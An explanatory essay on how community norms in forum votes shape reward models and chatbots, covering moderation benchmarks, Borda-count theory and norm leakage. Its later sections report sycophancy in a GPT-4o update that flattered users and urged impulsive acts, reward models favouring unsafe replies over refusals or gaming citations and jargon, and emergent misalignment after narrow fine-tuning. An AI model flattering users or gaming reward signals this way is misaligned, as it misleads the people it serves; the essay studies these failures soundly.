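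Research on jokes gives an idea of how large the local part can be. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) trained models to predict which of two jokes an audience prefers. The models' input was a language model's comparison of each pair on 17 qualities, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour, rather than the jokes themselves. The three sets of preferences came from Reddit votes, hired assessors and visitors to a joke-comparison site.

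| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on assessors | Tested on site visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Site visitors | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes predicted them very well but did no better than chance elsewhere. Researchers who tested it only on Reddit might have thought it had learned what is funny. The model trained on the assessors' choices did fairly well everywhere, and a few qualities, such as a clear punchline, were useful for all three audiences. So the audiences share some taste in jokes, but a model trained on one audience won't necessarily learn it. The comparison is imperfect because the jokes differed along with the audiences. Visitors to the site judged only machine-written one-liners, for example, so the Reddit model's failure may be partly due to unfamiliar jokes.

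A proper experiment would have every community judge the same replies. Researchers could take 200 replies to questions that might come up in any of ten communities, remove clues to their origin, and have ten members of each community judge every one. That would be 20,000 judgements, far fewer than the pairs in ComPRed. The replies should include some from other communities and some by language models, to cover answers that members would never post. Members should see the replies in random order, without scores or authors' names, and say whether each would be welcome in their community, which may differ from whether they personally like it.

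The judgements would then vary in three ways. Some replies would do better than others in all ten communities, which measures the common part of approval. Some would do better in one community than in another, which measures the local part. Members of the same community would also disagree with one another, and asking some of them to judge the same reply twice would show how much of that disagreement comes from carelessness.

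Silent conditioning would be impossible in such a test because all ten communities would judge the same text, leaving no clue in it to whose judgement the model is supposed to predict. A pooled model would therefore have to give the same answer for all ten. The performance gap between that model and one given the community's identity would measure how much the local part of approval matters. The main obstacle is recruitment, as Kumar and colleagues found, and the people who agree to take part may not be typical of those who vote.

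The result would also depend on which replies were chosen, so it would be best to report it separately for insults, jokes, advice and political opinions. A gap that stayed small even for replies written to divide the communities would be strong evidence of a large shared core. If the gap were large for jokes and political opinions but small for practical advice, developers would know where it matters most to tell a model which community it is in.

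## Whether models can enforce shared and local rules

Rule enforcement is a second test of what carries over from one community to another. A model trained on votes has to infer the norm behind them, but researchers can also give a model a community's written rules and test whether it can apply them. If it can, a developer could adapt one general model to thousands of communities by supplying each one's rules. Otherwise, the model needs something that the written rules leave out.

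Early systems learned mainly from moderators' past decisions. *Crossmod* let moderators with few past decisions of their own draw on decisions from other subreddits. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) considered the community and the preceding conversation, and covered over twenty types of norm, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the most harmful content. Its dataset, NormVio, contains about 20,000 Reddit conversations that end in a removed comment. However, its classifiers predict only a broad category, such as spam or incivility, and two subreddits can have very different rules within one category.

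### Naming the broken rule

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, built from public comments in which moderators told members which rule they had broken. It contains 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. The researchers paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to, and counted that comment as compliant. The model receives one comment at a time, along with the subreddit's description and rules, and chooses from a list of those rules plus "No rules broken". For a violation, only the exact rule counts as correct.

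Half the comments are compliant, so a model that always answers "No rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 55% when given only the comment, and about 58% when also given the discussion, the original post and any images. The best of the open Qwen3-VL models scored 52%.

Kachwala and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than a trivial baseline. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, but the baseline scores 50% by labeling every comment compliant, so it never catches a violation. GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43% of violations, compared with one in eight for a random choice among the eight options, and correctly judged 73% of compliant comments to be compliant. If violations count twice as much as compliant comments, GPT-5.2's lead over the baseline more than doubles, although the researchers describe this result as worse because its score falls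 to 53%. The baseline's score falls further, to 33%. Even so, moderators would have little use for a tool that wrongly flags about a quarter of compliant comments, because these far outnumber violations on Reddit.

Some of the errors may come from wrong labels. The researchers matched comments from before March 2023 to the rules that subreddits posted in November 2025, and some rules will have changed in between. Three of them checked 100 of the labeled violations by hand and found 96 labeled correctly. The "compliant" labels are less reliable, because moderators miss many violations. The researchers also broke ties between equally suitable comments by choosing the one with the lowest score, which makes an unnoticed violation more likely.

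GPT-5.2 scored 69% on pairs involving civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but only 47% on rules about evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort. The last three scores are below the baseline, but they rest on few cases. The test set in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) has 467 civility pairs but only 21 low-effort pairs. Those 21 pairs contain 42 comments, so the difference between 43% and 50% is three comments. GPT-5.2 correctly judged about 45% of the 200 comments in the three difficult types combined. This shows that these rules are harder than civility rules, but 200 comments are too few to show that GPT-5.2 does worse on them than the baseline.

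### An accusation in Santa Monica

The paper's main example comes from r/santamonica, where members were discussing a lawsuit over a hotel's redevelopment. One member told another, "You must work for Dell", then accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel and called him a "right wing a-hole". The subreddit has a general rule about respecting other members and a specific one against calling people paid shills just because they disagree. The correct answer was the rule about shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect, reasoning that the insult was a personal attack.

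But the insult was about Dell, who was not in the discussion, and the respect rule protects users of the subreddit. The remark directed at another member was the accusation of working for Dell, which GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned. The model seems to have chosen the respect rule because that rule usually applies to rude language. A moderator who followed the model's advice would still have acted against the right comment, and for a defensible reason, since accusing someone of being paid for their opinions is also disrespectful. The benchmark gives no credit for this.

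This kind of error could make civility rules look easier to enforce than they are. A model that picks the respect rule whenever a comment sounds hostile will get most civility violations right, but it will miss violations of narrower rules that overlap with civility. This may be why GPT-5.2 scored only 53% on the 72 pairs about hate speech, even though most communities prohibit it and developers have long trained models to detect it. Another possible reason is that moderators often remove the worst abuse without explanation, which leaves the benchmark with milder cases.

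### New communities and new rules

Suitably trained smaller models can transfer some of what they learn. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained ModQ-Select, a model that scores how well each of a community's rules fits a comment and picks the best match. They used NormVio and a new set of 40,534 comments from 413 communities on Lemmy, a federated alternative to Reddit that publishes its moderators' actions. For Lemmy, they had the rules in force at the time of each removal, which avoids the date mismatch in PluRule.

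The researchers kept 20 Lemmy communities and 20 rules out of training. The model scored lower on both, but still higher than earlier systems in nearly every category, so it had learned something about matching comments to rules that did not depend on one community. However, the test counted a rule as new if the model had not trained on it in that particular community. "No personal attacks" could count as new even if the model had seen it many times elsewhere. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply familiar rules in new communities, but weaker evidence that it can apply a rule unlike any it has seen.

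In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of transferring moderators' decisions to 30 unfamiliar subreddits. They combined models each trained on one of seven subreddits, or models each trained on one of five types of violation, such as incivility or low effort. The best community-based version had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the violation-based approach and 0.52 for GPT-4o without special training. But the community-based models were less consistent across subreddits. In one comparison, their scores ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch, while those of the violation-based models stayed between 0.58 and 0.69.

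One would expect this if a community's standards work well in similar communities and badly in others. But the steadier scores are less impressive than they look. Half the test comments were probably removals, in which case a model that flagged everything would also score 0.67.

### What the written rules leave out

Kim and colleagues tested whether written rules help a general model predict removals. ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.72 when the prompt included only the subreddit's name and 0.63 when it also included the rules. The drop may be due to the prompts, since one was about whether moderators would delete the comment and the other was about whether the rules prohibited it. In r/fantasyfootball, however, the rules raised the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, but a classifier trained on the subreddit's removals scored 0.82.

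Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that volunteer moderators apply rules using knowledge of their community that a prompt does not contain. They also warn that communities may reword their rules to suit the AI, so that the model's abilities start to determine the rules. The paper reports no experiment. Moderators' past decisions should contain some of their knowledge of the community, and Mazzoni and Failla tested whether those decisions help.

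Jev and Laya are models that read text but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. For each comment in PluRule, they chose among all the subreddit's rules, with or without precedents. The precedents were the five most similar comments from the same subreddit, along with the moderators' decisions on them. In the six largest communities, precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%. With precedents, Jev chose the right rule for 62% of violations, up from 37%, while its accuracy on compliant comments hardly changed.

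Across the whole test set, Mazzoni and Failla found a smaller gain, from 48.4% to 53.6%. The models had no precedents to use for more than half of the subreddits, because the training data included no past decisions from them. The model Laya gained 1.4 points on this test but lost 1.4 in the large communities.

The gain also depended on the type of rule. The figures for Jev below come from a run with longer inputs, in which its overall accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.4%. GPT-5.2 also had the discussion and images, so its scores are not directly comparable with Jev's.

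| Type of rule | Test pairs | GPT-5.2 | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 72 | 53% | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Evidence | 46 | 47% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Relevance | 33 | 44% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Low effort | 21 | 43% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Rules that fit no group | 713 | 59% | 51.4% | 60.7% |

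About half of the overall gain came from rules that fit no group, which are probably among the most local. These rules also had precedents citing the right rule more often than civility rules did (63% of cases compared with 52%). Low-effort rules did not benefit, but they had such precedents in only 19% of cases.

Precedents could help because they show how moderators interpret a rule, or only because they show which rules moderators cite most. A test with five random decisions from the same subreddit would help separate these explanations, since random decisions would show which rules are common without being especially relevant to the comment.

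Written instructions seem to work better when one policy covers a whole platform. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-5.2 on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with examples of past decisions. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 with the policy, and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 27 of these posts broke the policy, so small differences mean little. The policy also covers matters such as pornography, threats and self-harm, which models will have learned about from many other sources. Good results on it therefore do not show that the newer models could apply a local rule about paid shills, though they might score higher than GPT-5.2's 58%.

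### Why civility might be easier

Civility rules may be easier for models to enforce because many communities share them, because their wording is uniform, or because developers have trained models to recognise rudeness.

A type of rule can be common and still be hard for models to enforce. Rules against low-quality and off-topic posts are among the most common on Reddit, yet GPT-5.2 did badly on both. Kachwala and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.11 to 0.40, between how widespread a type of rule was and how well models did on it. But although many communities have off-topic rules, what counts as off-topic differs between them. Civility rules have much more similar content across communities, which could still make them easier to enforce.

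Uniform wording could refer to the rules or to the comments that break them. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), which follows Reddit's rules from 2011 to 2023, reports that the wording of safety rules ranges from legalistic prohibitions to "don't be a dick". Comments that break these rules are probably more uniform, because people use many of the same insults everywhere. A low-effort comment, by contrast, can contain almost any words. On Lemmy, Samory and colleagues had their best result, an F1 score of 0.97, on the exposure of private information, although it was one of the rarest categories. They attribute the high score to the category's distinctive language. On Reddit, the same type of model scored only 0.76 on this category, one of its lowest results.

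To find out how much models rely on their training, researchers could show them the same insults under two sets of rules, one that forbids insults and one that invites them, as r/RoastMe does. A model that applies the rules should change its answer, while one that flags rudeness out of habit will not. They could also test the effect of wording by rewriting the insults without rude words. If accuracy on civility rules then fell to the level seen for rules about relevance or low effort, recognisable vocabulary would explain most of the difference.

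Separating the effect of sharing from that of training is harder, because a norm that many communities share also appears more often in training data. Researchers could try to separate them by inventing two rules that no community has. Violations of one, such as a ban on mentioning prices, would be easy to spot from their wording, while violations of the other, such as a ban on answering a question nobody asked, would not. They would then train one small model on equal numbers of examples of each invented rule and of civility, and test it on communities it had not seen. If it learned the ban on prices as well as it learned civility, a model could enforce a rule that was not widely shared, as long as the rule had recognisable violations and enough training examples. If it still learned civility better, the likely reason would be what it had learned before the experiment, since its earlier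 training data could have included many examples of civility rules but none of the invented ones.

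## What a pooled reward model does with disagreement

A reward model trained on pooled feedback can't look up a community's rules before it judges a reply, as a moderation tool can. If one community prefers a joke and another prefers a sourced answer, and the text doesn't reveal which community the comparison came from, the model must still give each reply a single score. Training therefore settles the disagreement by some rule, whether or not the developer chose one.

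*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input. In pooled training, this includes the community. The paper proved that standard training on comparisons with hidden context ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against each of the other replies, averaged over those replies.

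### Why scores follow average win rates

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit of the Bradley–Terry formula, every reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this property to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If a reply wins 60% of its comparisons on average but its current score predicts 55%, raising the score lowers the total penalty, so training raises it until the two averages match. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank replies in the same order as their win rates.

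Here is an invented example in which three communities judge the same three replies to a question:

| Community | Share of comparisons | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Meme forum | 50% | joke, personal story, sourced answer |
| Science forum | 30% | sourced answer, personal story, joke |
| Support forum | 20% | personal story, sourced answer, joke |

The story beats the joke in 50% of comparisons and the sourced answer in 70%, so its average is 60%. The other averages follow in the same way:

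| Reply | Average win rate | If each community counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Personal story | 60% | 67% |
| Joke | 50% | 33% |
| Sourced answer | 40% | 50% |

The winning reply is the first choice of only the smallest community, but it wins because no community ranks it last. If each community has equal weight, it still wins, but the joke falls from second place to last. The order of the other two replies therefore depends on how many comparisons each community supplied.

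The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the story, 0 for the joke and −0.27 for the sourced answer. They predict that 57% of judges prefer the story to the joke, but only half do. The joke ties with both of the other replies, while the story clearly beats the sourced answer, and a single score per reply cannot represent this pattern.

Small differences in score can have large effects on the policy. The policy that maximises the objective given earlier multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(score/β). Kumar and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, a model that originally wrote the three replies equally often would write the story 93% of the time, the joke 6% and the sourced answer less than 1%.

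### What averaging keeps and what it loses

In principle, pooled training preserves the preferences that all communities share, because averaging does not reverse them. If every community prefers reply A to reply B, then any community that ranks B above a third reply also ranks A above it, so A must rank higher on average. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives a result for such pairs from the Borda theorem. However, pooled training cannot learn prohibitions from removed comments that are missing from the data.

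Real reward models give a weaker guarantee, because training cannot set each reply's score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model using a weighted sum of features can rank reply B above reply A even when every judge prefers A. This can happen because the same weights must also fit the other comparisons, which can outweigh the unanimous one. The proof does not show how often this happens.

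Averaging does not always favour the reply that a majority prefers. Suppose the meme forum's share rises to 55% and the others fall to 27% and 18%. The joke beats each of the other replies in a majority of comparisons, but the story still has the higher average, 59% to 55%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward models inherit from Borda count. But for a model that will talk to people from all three forums, a reply that nobody ranks last may be the better choice. The usual criticism of Borda count is that it favours bland replies over ones that people love or hate.

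Other rules have drawbacks too. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace mixed labels with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks each reply by how many others it beats in a majority vote. With a 55% share, the meme forum would determine the whole ranking. Reddit votes have a similar effect inside each community, because a pair gets the same label whether nearly all voters favoured the winner or just over half did.

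Averaging comparisons also ignores how strongly people feel. The common part of approval, as defined earlier, is the average of scores across communities, and it cannot always be recovered from comparisons. Suppose two equally large communities both give reply A a score of 0. If they give reply B +3 and −1, B's average is +1. If they give it +1 and −3, its average is −1. Half the comparisons favour B in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish them.

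Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although it matters greatly to the students who need it. But giving strong feelings less weight also stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating. If communities disagree about every reply to a similar degree, ranking by win rate usually gives the same order as ranking by average approval. Jokes are probably an exception, because communities disagree about them more than about most replies.

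A ranking also doesn't show how many replies are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), groups of three annotators judged replies to 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts a majority accepted more than one reply. A model trained only to prefer the winning reply would learn to avoid some replies that most annotators found acceptable.

### How well the theorem fits forum data

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each reply. Forum data meet none of these conditions. Each Reddit thread also belongs to one subreddit, so, unlike in the example, three communities never judge the same replies. Their preferences mix only when the model treats replies in different threads as similar, for instance by learning to reward or penalize jokes in general.

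The text may also reveal the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two sets of prompts differed so much that a model could predict the standard from the prompt. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. The Borda result therefore describes a pooled model best on questions that could have come from any community.

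The ranking also depends on which replies are included. With shares of 55%, 27% and 18%, adding two jokes that nobody can tell apart from the first would put the jokes narrowly ahead of the story, even though people's preferences had not changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but someone must still decide which replies count as similar.

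### Predicting a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and calculates

P(A is preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This version can reproduce the win rates in the first example almost exactly by giving the joke a very large σ. A large σ warns the developer that judgements of a reply vary, but not which community likes it. It could also mean that everyone judges jokes carelessly.

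On the relabelled data, the method detected the mixture of standards. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but 53% for the two combined. The researchers then ranked replies by the low end of each reply's predicted range of scores, which penalises replies that only one standard favours. In a test on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful material, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of pairs, and the best cautious version did so in 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

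The same caution, applied to communities, would steer a model away from anything some of them dislike, including jokes that others would welcome. Among later approaches, *Differential Voting* (2026) changes the training penalty so that the model approximates other voting rules, and *MiCRo* (2025) fits several reward functions, one for each hidden group.

### What decides each community's weight

In pooled training, a community's weight is roughly its share of the pairs. Kumar and colleagues' training data show how uneven the shares can be:

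| Field | Subreddits | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 52% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 18% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 17% |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 12% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 2% |

Each field had its own model, so gender subreddits did not affect the history model. A single model trained on the whole dataset would give gender subreddits about 25 times the weight of history ones. The number of pairs also varies widely within fields. For example, r/personalfinance supplies eight times as many as r/povertyfinance.

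Thread length is another cause, besides community size. A thread with n comments can yield up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five comments and 1,225 for fifty. Kumar and colleagues kept at most five pairs per thread, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since many threads yield fewer than five.

Strict communities can therefore have less influence on a pooled model. Kumar and colleagues set aside a random sample of threads for testing, and it has more questions from r/AskHistorians (274) than from r/history (199). But r/AskHistorians supplied only 5,642 training pairs, while r/history supplied 15,022. Moderators on r/AskHistorians remove many answers, which leaves fewer to compare. The researchers also discarded comments containing web addresses, which probably excluded some answers that linked to their sources.

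Another filter dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. The remaining data therefore has no pairs that set a one-sentence joke against a detailed answer of six or more sentences, although communities might differ sharply on which they prefer.

### Why the data never compare communities directly

Both replies in a pair come from the same thread, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Any constant that a community adds to every score therefore cancels, so a subreddit where scores run into the thousands gets no extra weight per pair. But the data contain no comparisons between a good answer in a science forum and a good joke in a meme forum. When a chatbot has to choose between the two, the reward model relies on whatever it generalised from comparisons within each forum. For the same reason, a developer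 cannot treat every reply above a fixed score as acceptable, because the zero point may differ between prompts.

### How forum votes entered model training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic trained preference models first on public data, including forum votes, and then on smaller sets of comparisons for particular tasks. The public data comprised 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 1.4 million from Wikipedia and 1.1 million from Reddit, so about 70% came from Stack Exchange. In the Wikipedia pairs, the better version of a passage was the one after an editor had reverted vandalism.

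The Reddit pairs came from about 50 subreddits that the team thought had the best data, including r/AskHistorians and r/Showerthoughts. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlapped with one of their later datasets. A community can therefore have zero weight for reasons unrelated to its norms.

The preparatory stage helped most when the later dataset was small. It also worked better when the model learned to label each reply good or bad than when it learned to rank the two. With 500 later pairs, the advantage was about five percentage points. The team suspected that models had to unlearn the forums' rankings, which would make sense if those rankings were partly local. Labelling replies good or bad still doesn't compare communities, because every pair contributes one good reply and one bad one.

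The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, last updated in March 2023, is a public collection of this kind of data, with 385,563 comment pairs from 18 subreddits. The subreddits were chosen because their members valued helpful answers with some objective basis. As in Kumar and colleagues' later dataset, the preferred comment could not be the earlier one. The creators collected up to 7,500 posts per subreddit, but r/AskEngineers has 62,888 pairs and r/AskHistorians has 3,541. They warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, has more than a million pairs and adds Stack Exchange.

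Public information about current practice is limited. The clearest recent account is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), whose team included developers of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team trained three separate models, on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five benchmarks. It matched the choices of users comparing chatbots 63% of the time, while the Reddit model matched them 55% of the time, not far above guessing. The team therefore trained its main model on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone.

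A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well as one trained on the whole network, so some qualities of a good answer seem to carry over between subjects. But the benchmarks mostly consist of requests to an assistant, so they would not show whether a model's scores reflect which communities welcome jokes. Training on more data made models better at detecting errors but not at predicting subjective preferences.

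The model was also slower to learn the minority preference, which was for shorter answers. Early in training, it chose correctly in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. The second figure then rose slowly while the first held steady. If the same is true of community norms, a model will learn the norms of well-represented communities first and may never see enough examples from small communities to learn theirs.

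Wang and colleagues report that adding the model to Qwen's internal training process improved results on in-house tests by 4% to 8%. Before adding it, they trained the model further on other preference data, so it is unclear how much the finished chatbot reflects the voters' taste.

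## How local norms leak into a global policy

When a developer tunes a policy against a pooled reward model, the policy learns whatever the reward model has learned about approval, including norms that hold in only some communities. Norm leakage occurs when the policy applies such a norm in settings where it does not hold. A chatbot that answers a grieving user with a one-line joke might be an example. Learning from Reddit to avoid racist slurs is not leakage, because nearly every community shares that norm. Leakage can happen in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

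### Local norms learned as general preferences

Suppose a reward model trains on votes from a history forum where answers with sources get more votes. It could learn that sources earn approval on history questions, or that they earn approval on any question. The forum's votes support both lessons equally. Only votes from communities where sources do not help would favour the narrower lesson, and the model would also need some clue in the text to tell those communities from the history forum.

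Some groups of raters reward opposite things. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to describe how pairs of replies differed in terms of a few qualities, then measured how each quality affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, but hurt in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets.

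A reward model can also overgeneralise a norm that appears in its data in only one kind of situation. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to what people had asked, so the raters were probably enforcing something like "stay on topic". Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, even in answers to questions about it. The researchers raise this risk but did not test whether it happens.

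The evidence about refusals is stronger. LMArena's visitors tended to vote against replies that refused a request, even when the request was toxic and the other reply was unsafe. A small reward model trained on their votes chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on the safety questions of a separate benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of the pairs of replies, the figure rose to 46.2%, and the model's other abilities hardly changed. The visitors' votes had therefore shaped the model's choices on questions from outside LMArena.

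The norm of citing sources also varies between groups of raters. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on chatbots that search the web. Replies with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim beside them (coefficient 0.273) were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it (0.285). These are correlations, so something else about the replies may explain them.

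Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects their votes on answers to scientific questions, reports that they prefer relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes, adjusting for the replies' length and content. Raising the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered a reply's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. A model that learned from the public's votes might add citations for show, and researchers would probably like its answers less.

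Training can also strengthen a weak preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of two replies contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had a language model add jargon to other replies while keeping their content. When comparing the versions with and without jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, because they favoured jargon much more often than people did. Perhaps the original raters chose jargon mainly where a technical answer suited the question, and the reward models learned to score it highly in general.

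The clearest case in a deployed chatbot is ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this use rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", and the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures increased in Nerdy replies during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without that prompt.

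This happened even though the prompt specified which personality to use, a cue that pooled training lacks. The cue had a large effect. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. The other third still appeared in conversations where nobody had asked for the nerdy personality.

OpenAI also found mentions of the creatures in the example replies used to train GPT-5.5, and noted that developers often reuse text from one model to train the next. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. A norm can therefore persist outside the setting in which a developer rewarded it.

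### "Delve" and the people who rate replies

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people noticed that language models overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". One popular explanation is that AI companies hire many of their raters in African countries, where these words may be more common in everyday English. If so, the raters' local usage has spread to users worldwide. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) treats human feedback as one of several possible causes, along with the choice of algorithm and the settings used to generate text.

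In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested the feedback explanation by having two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, starting from the middle of each. One version had only been trained to predict text, while the other had received further training, including on human preferences. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

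They then tested whether raters like such words. They prepared 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length and topic, in which one abstract had many of the words the further training had promoted and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies hire. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the abstract with more of the words.

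The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent even though each participant gave about 19. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they compared its estimate with zero instead of 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

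The researchers also excluded every abstract containing any of 21 notorious AI words, including "delve", because the public had already turned against some of them. Where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs.

The evidence for a dialect effect is weaker still. All the participants came from the same broad regions, so the experiment cannot show whether raters in Britain or the United States would have chosen differently. Juzek and Ward say that follow-up work has not found support for the dialect explanation, and they suggest two others. One is that raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models arrived. The other is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case hiring people elsewhere would change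 little. Human feedback is a plausible cause of the overuse, but nobody has shown that the words come from a particular group's English.

### Approval in the moment

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI added instructions to limit the damage late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

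The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off. But OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

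The norm that spread in this case belongs to a kind of conversation more than to a community. People describing a bad day often welcome agreement. Agreement is a poor response to someone about to send a furious email to their boss, although that person may be just as likely to press thumbs-up. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It also blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", in a line quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

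Forum votes might not have encouraged the same flattery, because most voters on a forum are bystanders, while the person who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT is the one being flattered. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, Reddit users preferred replies that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences. A model trained on their votes could be too harsh with people who need encouragement.

OpenAI's account is first-hand, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The company made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in the short term while getting worse, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data were the main cause.

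### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. What the models learned therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its content.

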